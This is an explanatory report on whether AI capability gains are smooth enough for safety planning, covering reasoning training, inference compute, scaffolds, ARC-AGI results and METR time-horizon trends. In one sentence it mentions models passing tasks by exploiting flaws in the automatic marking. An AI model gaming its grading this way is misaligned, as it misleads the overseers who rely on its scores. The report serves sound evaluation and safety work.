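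A curve fitted to one recipe also does not transfer to the next. When Khatri and colleagues made the calculations in the network's final layer more precise, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that led on small budgets fell behind on large ones. The researchers could usually tell this from the early part of a run, but only after someone had invented the recipe and tried it. Their main forecasts are for problems from the same collection as the training problems, mostly in mathematics, and do not show how far the gains carry over to other work.

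### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

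A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 72%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 of the problems and the trained model solves only 80.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of it.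 By contrast, training a model on the output of a stronger one expanded what it could solve in their experiments.

Other researchers disagree. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project in which researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that this training can take a model beyond its base if the problems follow a planned progression, or curriculum. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods they tested and call for longer training and better exploration. Their models were also small compared with o1, so their results may not extend to the largest training runs.

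The dispute matters for safety mainly because it affects whether laboratories can get early warning of new abilities. If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, a laboratory could give the base model several hundred attempts at each task and see roughly what reasoning training will make reliable. This would work for tasks that a program can check, including some kinds of hacking. If the training creates abilities, this test could miss them.

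The dispute matters much less for how dangerous the finished model is. If training raises a model's success rate on each step of a twenty-step plan from 50% to 99%, its chance of completing the plan rises from about one in a million to 82%, even though it could already do every step some of the time.

### A new curve and the three tolerances

The step was within the plan's own limit on size. On the mock AIME, GPT-4o scored 6% and o1 scored 73%, with o1-preview and o1-mini in between, and R1 gained 37 points over V3. Neither o1 nor R1 reached 90%, and no leading model in Epoch AI's scores did so until GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's gain was still very large for a few months, and a safety team that expected ordinary progress in mathematics would have been badly wrong.

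Such steps have also been rare, with only one in Epoch AI's division by model type between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2026. A company could respond to surprises that infrequent with an emergency effort. The faster rate of progress is a more lasting problem for the plan, because reasoning models take about eight months to make progress that would have taken ordinary models 18. Part of this speedup reflects faster growth in inputs, which the premise allows, but a team that needs a year to build a safeguard would be late whatever the cause.

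The limit on generality is the hardest part of the case to judge. Reasoning training improved performance in mathematics, programming and science together, so the gains were much broader than a narrow skill. Yet the clearest gains are on problems with checkable answers, and one of the four measures in the April study did not speed up. Shah and colleagues expect a model's weaker abilities to hold it back after a sudden gain. For reasoning models, these would be the abilities that a program cannot grade. This limit would protect more against harms that depend on judgement or persuasion than against hacking, where success is easy to check.

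o1 and R1 were already public when Google DeepMind published its plan in April 2025, so reasoning training is not a later development that refutes the plan's forecast. Ho and colleagues, including Shah, later described reasoning models as "a notable algorithmic improvement and paradigm shift". They also found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The concern in the plan was that a new training technique's curve might begin far above the old one. The curve for reasoning training began five to nine months ahead of the old one, close enough that the first models could be mistaken for ordinary scatter, and then climbed faster.

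The premise therefore holds in this case, but in a weaker form. Capability rose smoothly with inputs while developers kept to one method, but that method's curve did not predict where the next one's would start or how steep it would be. A developer can learn both from small training runs before committing to a large one, as Khatri and colleagues did when they compared recipes. Regulators and rival laboratories usually have to wait for the release to find out.

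## Gains added after training by more computation and better tools

A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but the model can do much more if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts at a problem, or runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act step by step. Inference-time compute is the computation spent on answering, and elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do. Both matter for the continuity premise because they can raise a model's abilities after its developer has finished testing it.

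### Longer reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, plots the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against inference-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly as compute grew by equal factors. Many later results have roughly the same shape:

S(T) ≈ a + b · log₁₀ T

S is the score, T is the number of tokens the model may use, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. Every tenfold increase in tokens adds b points, so each further gain of b points takes ten times as many additional tokens as the one before. The formula holds only over a limited range, because scores cannot pass 100% and often level off well before that.

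Extra reasoning can replace some training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times as much inference-time compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute, with gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a similar rate. Matching a model's performance with a tenth of the training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Models trained with more compute still scored higher at every level of inference compute, so extra reasoning cannot replace training entirely.

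### Many attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is about 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. A user with 300 times the computation can therefore nearly always get at least one success from a model that usually fails on a single attempt. This works only if the chance of success on each attempt is above zero and the attempts are independent. A model that fails because it has misunderstood the problem may make the same mistake every time.

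*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed about 97% of them. The actual gain was slower because some bugs were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible.

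This variation between problems helps explain why scores rise with the logarithm of compute. If a benchmark's problems ranged evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from certain success to one success in 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts would bring about a quarter more of the problems within reach. The total score would then rise in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of attempts. Brown and colleagues fitted their results with c ≈ e^(a·k^b), where c is the share of problems solved at least once, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants. The curve fitted most models and tasks well, but not all. On a set of competitive programming problems, a small Google model solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while no model in the Pythia family solved any, even with 10,000 attempts.

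More attempts help only if someone can recognise a correct answer. A program can run tests on code or check each line of a formal proof, but for many other problems the user has to choose between answers without knowing which is right. Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on mathematics problems, increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they had to choose a single answer for each problem, the share they got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, whether they took the most common answer or had another model rate the candidates.

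Voting, which means taking a model's most common answer over many attempts, works better when the model is already right fairly often. On the AIME, voting among 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, while voting raised GPT-4o's only from 9% to 13%. OpenAI raised o1's score to 93% by using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers. OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and tested it on the problems from an international olympiad. It scored 213 points when allowed 50 submissions per problem and 362, which is above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000.

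Retrying also weakens Google DeepMind's argument that complex harmful plans require a reliable model. The twenty-step plan in the earlier example, with a 50% chance of success at each step, has about a one in a million chance of being completed. If the user can see when a step has failed and can attempt each step up to ten times, that chance rises to 98%, and each step takes only two attempts on average. The argument still holds where a failed step raises an alarm or uses up something the user cannot replace.

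### o3 and the ARC puzzles

The best-known early demonstration of spending more on each answer came from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of a preview version of o3 on 100 private puzzles in December 2024:

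| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

The costs are later estimates based on the price of a related model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

The larger budget used about 172 times as much compute and added 12 points, or about five points per tenfold increase. Most of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% therefore came at the smaller budget. ARC Prize described o3 as a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities, but the cause of the increase is unclear because OpenAI had changed the training method, let the model use far more tokens, and trained it on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

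The best models have since come close to the maximum score on every benchmark in the series. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

### Software around the model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the scaffold. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares two scaffolds. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Across the games that the model solved with both scaffolds, the second used 49% fewer tokens. The second scaffold raised the score while using less computation, so no one could have predicted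 the gain from a curve of score against tokens.

The choice of scaffold also exaggerates the most recent jump on this benchmark. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at nearly 100% eight weeks later, but only GPT-6 had its reasoning kept between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from GPT-5.6 with similar settings. When both models use similar scaffolds, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7% with the simpler one, or from 38.3% to 99.9% with the better one. These gains of 55 and 62 points in eight weeks are still very large, but only the published scores go from near zero to above 90%.

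Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each one they estimated the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

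C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would have produced an equally good model without the improvement. In one example, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion weights to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. This took about 0.1% of the original training compute. On tests of facts and arithmetic, the model beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train.

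Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, although some improvements increased the compute needed for each answer, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate used earlier, a fivefold gain is worth about 14 months of scaling and a twentyfold gain about 26 months.

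These conversions apply to particular tasks, not to general capability. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have adopted many of these techniques since 2023, so their own tests should now include much of the benefit.

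### How the test budget changes the result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much of a model's ability tests miss when they limit tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget in hacking tests added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model scoring 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million. That rise, which would be about five points per doubling, could take a model past a danger threshold that it seemed to be well below.

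The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of security task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A laboratory that extrapolated from tests at the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both the models' current abilities and their rate of improvement.

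AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which is where newer models improve most. A low score can therefore mean that the test stopped too early.

Larger budgets do not help on every benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks. Average scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by about one point or less on two software benchmarks, where the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

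On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the models received feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, whereas a user who did not know the answer would still have to pick it out.

The best way to use a token budget also varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens among ten short attempts instead of using them all on one long attempt raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting them added only three points, and three of the newer models scored lower than they did with one long attempt. A laboratory that tests each model in only one way can therefore underestimate its abilities, even with a large token budget.

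### An input that users control

The continuity premise counts computation as an input and predicts that scores will rise smoothly with inference-time compute. A laboratory can measure this curve before release, and expensive tests may also show it what models will soon do cheaply. In December 2025, for example, ARC Prize (2025) verified a scaffold by Poetiq, a startup, that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the same month, and it scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

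But the developer does not control this input after release. At the rate in AISI's example, a user who spends ten times the tested budget gains about 18 points, at least until the curve levels off. Ord points out that people with more money can now get more capable AI from the same model. A criminal who needs to succeed at only a few tasks can concentrate their spending on those.

A developer can deal with much of this by spending more on tests. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost around $3,500. That is very little for a company that trains advanced models, though matching an attacker who puts a large sum into one target would cost far more. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues for reporting performance as a curve over compute and for updating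 companies' safety frameworks to reflect realistic high-compute use.

Google DeepMind acknowledges in its safety plan that better methods are harder to plan for. Many academic studies of emergence vary model size but keep the scaffold fixed, so they may miss larger jumps that come from better scaffolds. A company decides whether to use a new elicitation method internally, but Google DeepMind warns that a method discovered outside the company could be "potentially destabilizing" if it greatly improved models already in use and required only ordinary paid access. Many users would suddenly have access to abilities that had never been tested for safety.

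Poetiq's scaffold is a harmless example of such a discovery. It came from outside Google, and Poetiq reported similar gains from the same method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The gain stayed within the plan's limits on size and generality, since it was 23 points on one kind of puzzle, and an ordinary model nearly matched it within weeks. But this is only one case, and a method that improved a model's memory or planning could help with many kinds of task at once.

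In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI expect developers to find it increasingly hard to anticipate improvements made after training. A scaffold costs little compared with pretraining, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it. Some users may also have secret data or specialised equipment that the developer cannot include in its tests.

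These discoveries could also come more often than the plan can handle, because they do not follow the company's release schedule. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, with protections starting at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what an attacker with given resources could get from a model within a given time, and monitoring its use after release. A buffer can cover the gain from a method nobody has thought of yet, but only if that gain is no larger than the developer allowed for.

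## The length of tasks that models can complete

Most benchmarks can't measure further improvement once models score near 100%. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, which lets it cover a much wider range of ability, although it too reaches a limit once models can do the longest tasks in the set. It can compare GPT-2, which in 2019 managed tasks that take a person about a second, with models that complete tasks that take a person a working day. The horizon has grown exponentially over that range, and many people treat this trend as the best evidence that AI progress is steady enough to plan around.

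### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

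A model then attempts each task several times, inside a scaffold that lets it run code and use other tools. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve when drawn against the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

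Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases. When t = h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task, so the 80% horizon is one hour. If β were 0.5, the model would succeed more often on long tasks but less often on short ones, and the 80% horizon would shrink to 15 minutes.

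The curve is relevant to the limit that Google DeepMind's plan puts on the size of a jump. With β = 1, the horizon must grow 81-fold, or by more than six doublings, for success on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%. That takes nearly four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and nearly two years if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Performance on single tasks is much less gradual. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data: when a model tried a task repeatedly, it got all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Much of the gradual rise therefore comes from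 averaging over tasks that a model either can or cannot do, as it does on ordinary benchmarks.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, though people often read it as two hours of independent work by the model. A model that succeeds at such a task usually finishes several times faster than a human. Users also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at 99%, because that would require about 300 very different tasks at each length.

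METR's figures also come mostly from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which have complete instructions and clear criteria for success. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world is about two minutes.

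Even within software, METR's human times come from people new to the task, such as a freelance contractor on their first day. Someone who already knows the code would need less time, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, gives the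 new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The estimates differ more than they seem to at first sight:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2019, with old estimates for the earliest | 196 days | 3.6 times |
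| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Leading models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the change came from the new tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, although METR had tested mostly the same models. With the new tasks, the estimated length of task that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could complete fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The ratio between the two estimates went from 54 to 91, though neither model had changed. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

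Estimates for individual models have wide margins of error. The last column of the next table converts each 95% interval into months of progress, assuming that task length doubles every 3.6 months.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 8 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 6 months |
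| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 10 months |

By the time METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it had few tasks long enough to test the model. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and none took longer than 30. METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A far stronger model would have produced much the same result, because there were almost no harder tasks to distinguish it from Mythos Preview.

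The longer tasks in the November update raised this ceiling. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A 40-hour week would put the result at that upper threshold a month early, though on a different set of tasks. By March, when the estimate for Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. She had based it on the seven-month trend and allowed for only a little acceleration.

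### What a straight line can show

METR's chart plots the horizon against release date, so a straight line supports the continuity premise only if inputs also grew at a steady rate. Suppose training compute were the only input and grew fourfold a year throughout. Each tenfold increase in compute would then multiply the horizon by about 7 at the old pace and by about 46 at the pace of the November estimate.

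That would be a large change in the return on compute, and perhaps the kind of acceleration that Shah and colleagues count as a jump. But developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and research effort over the same years, so total inputs probably grew faster too. The chart cannot distinguish a higher return on compute from faster growth in total inputs. Epoch AI's comparison of curves, which included METR's horizons, has the same limitation because it also measured progress by date.

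A straight trend line can also hide jumps that matter to a safety team. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had an estimated time horizon of 5.3 hours. At the trend's rate of doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have grown to about 8 hours by then. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which put it two and a half months ahead of that trend and almost six months ahead of the older trend of doubling every seven months. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, so on that evidence alone it might have been no better than Opus 4.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both models take the same tasks and share some of the same errors.

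In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry found that Opus 4.6's lead over the trend depended on a handful of tasks. When he excluded the tasks METR has published, about 15% of the total, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7, slightly below the trend. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks, and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others.

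Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the published tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. He also suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. The gain on the one task that went from 0% to 100% was narrow, but it was as abrupt as any that Google DeepMind's premise rules out. Averaged with the other results, it looked like a general improvement of a few months. For a company worried about AI that does AI research, those five tasks deserved more attention than the average.

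The logarithmic scale makes such departures look small. The chart covers almost 15 doublings, from GPT-2 at about two seconds to Mythos Preview at 16 hours. If the trend doubles every 3.6 months, a model seven months ahead of it would have four times the expected horizon, but its point would be less than a seventh of the chart's height above the line. That gap would look like ordinary scatter to a reader, but a team that needs nine months to build a safeguard would lose seven of those months.

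Very large jumps would still be visible, and none has appeared. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning could take models to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5, which was released that month. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jump, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

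This is useful evidence for the continuity premise, because a specific mechanism for a jump was in place and no jump occurred. It is less decisive now than it was at the time, because the original interval for GPT-5 ended at 4 hours 41 minutes, which ruled out eight hours, while the version 1.1 interval extends to exactly eight hours.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that four reasonable models fitted the version 1.1 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A laboratory could therefore choose one of these curves in good faith and still greatly overestimate how much time it has.

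### Equal distances that differ in difficulty

On METR's chart, every tenfold increase in the horizon covers the same distance. This would be fair if a task's difficulty for a model rose linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether it does, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models.

They estimated how difficult each task was for models from the pattern of successes and failures, and related it to human time through a flexible curve that could bend where the data required. In place of METR's straight relationship, they used

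log-odds of success = a − β · f(log₂ t)

where a is the model's ability, t is again the human time, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. The fitted f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks of three.

Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat region, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the tasks a model can complete. On the steeper parts, the same gain moves the horizon much less. Because of this scale, the chart can show a jump when ability has risen only slightly, and it can make a real jump in ability look ordinary.

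The correction changes the estimates most for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' revised estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The revised curves also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight version did, on every score the researchers used.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results gives it some support. When they plotted each model's rescaled ability a instead of its horizon, the points almost matched those in METR's original chart. The straight line may therefore describe a steady rise in ability on these tasks, and the hours attached to it may be only approximately right. That would fit well with the continuity premise, which is about ability.

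They also warn that f could become flat or steep again beyond one day, where METR had few tasks. If it became flat, horizons could go from days to months with little change in ability. A chart of horizons would show a dramatic acceleration, and a company would have to decide whether to treat it as an acceleration in ability.

### Errors in the human times

The vertical axis is based on how long tasks take people, and METR has poor data on this for the longest tasks, which now matter most. In version 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Barry found that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of three. When measurements are this noisy, the largest values tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks probably take people less time than listed.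 Correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Estimates of individual horizons were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

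The reason the doubling time holds up is simple. Write the trend as

H(T) = H₀ · 2^(T/d)

where T is the time elapsed, H₀ the starting horizon and d the doubling time. If every human time is too long by the same factor, H₀ is too large by that factor and d does not change. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can alter d. ErnestScribbler could not test one such error, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data.

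Even that would make little difference over the whole history. METR's tasks span about 10,000-fold in length, or 13 doublings. If the longest were overstated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true number would be 12, and the doubling time would lengthen by about 8%. But there are only four doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, and Mythos Preview, at 16 hours, so the same error within that range would remove one of them and lengthen the doubling time by a third. The long-run rate is therefore well established, but the recent acceleration, which a safety team's schedule depends on, rests on the part of the scale with the fewest human measurements.

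### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also measure how well AI does their own staff's work. OpenAI published such figures in November 2026, and Google included some in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares these figures with what METR's trend would imply and finds a very large gap.

Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models on 1 September 2026 had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. At least part of the larger gap therefore comes from comparing the companies' figures with estimates for stronger models.

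Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend. In Naam's view, benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark, and forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate both what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving.

METR had made some of the same points about its own measure. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Some of the gap may also come from how experienced the human worker is assumed to be. METR assumes a worker who starts with little background, so if OpenAI and Google count the minutes an experienced employee would need, METR would give the same task a longer human time.

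One of three further objections from Naam's critics is that the index may be a poor basis for the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from other benchmarks. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly five index points, so an error of ten points would change the ratios fourfold. Using an 80% success rate adds to the uncertainty, since Moss argues that METR's own 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

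Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Naam considers that secrecy irresponsible.

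Impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap. Real requests sometimes lack necessary information or need access that the model does not have. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours when every task is possible. If 15% of requests at every length were impossible, the model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. On the logistic curve, it does that only for tasks of 15 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon would fall eightfold with no change in the model. If 20% of requests were impossible, its 80% horizon would be zero.

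This would not make the internal figures wrong, since employees care whether a task gets done, and an impossible request wastes their time like any other failure. But an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would then reflect the requests more than the model's ability.

The internal figures have mixed implications for the continuity premise. They suggest that fast gains on benchmarks do not immediately produce equally fast gains in general capability, which is what Shah and colleagues' argument about weaker abilities predicts. A surprise could still come later if one missing ability, such as learning a company's unwritten habits, explained most of a 33-fold gap. A model that acquired that ability could then gain up to five doublings in practical usefulness while its benchmark scores hardly moved. Neither Naam's comparison nor METR's chart shows whether the gap has one cause or many.

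### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update addressed the same gap by adding tasks that a program cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

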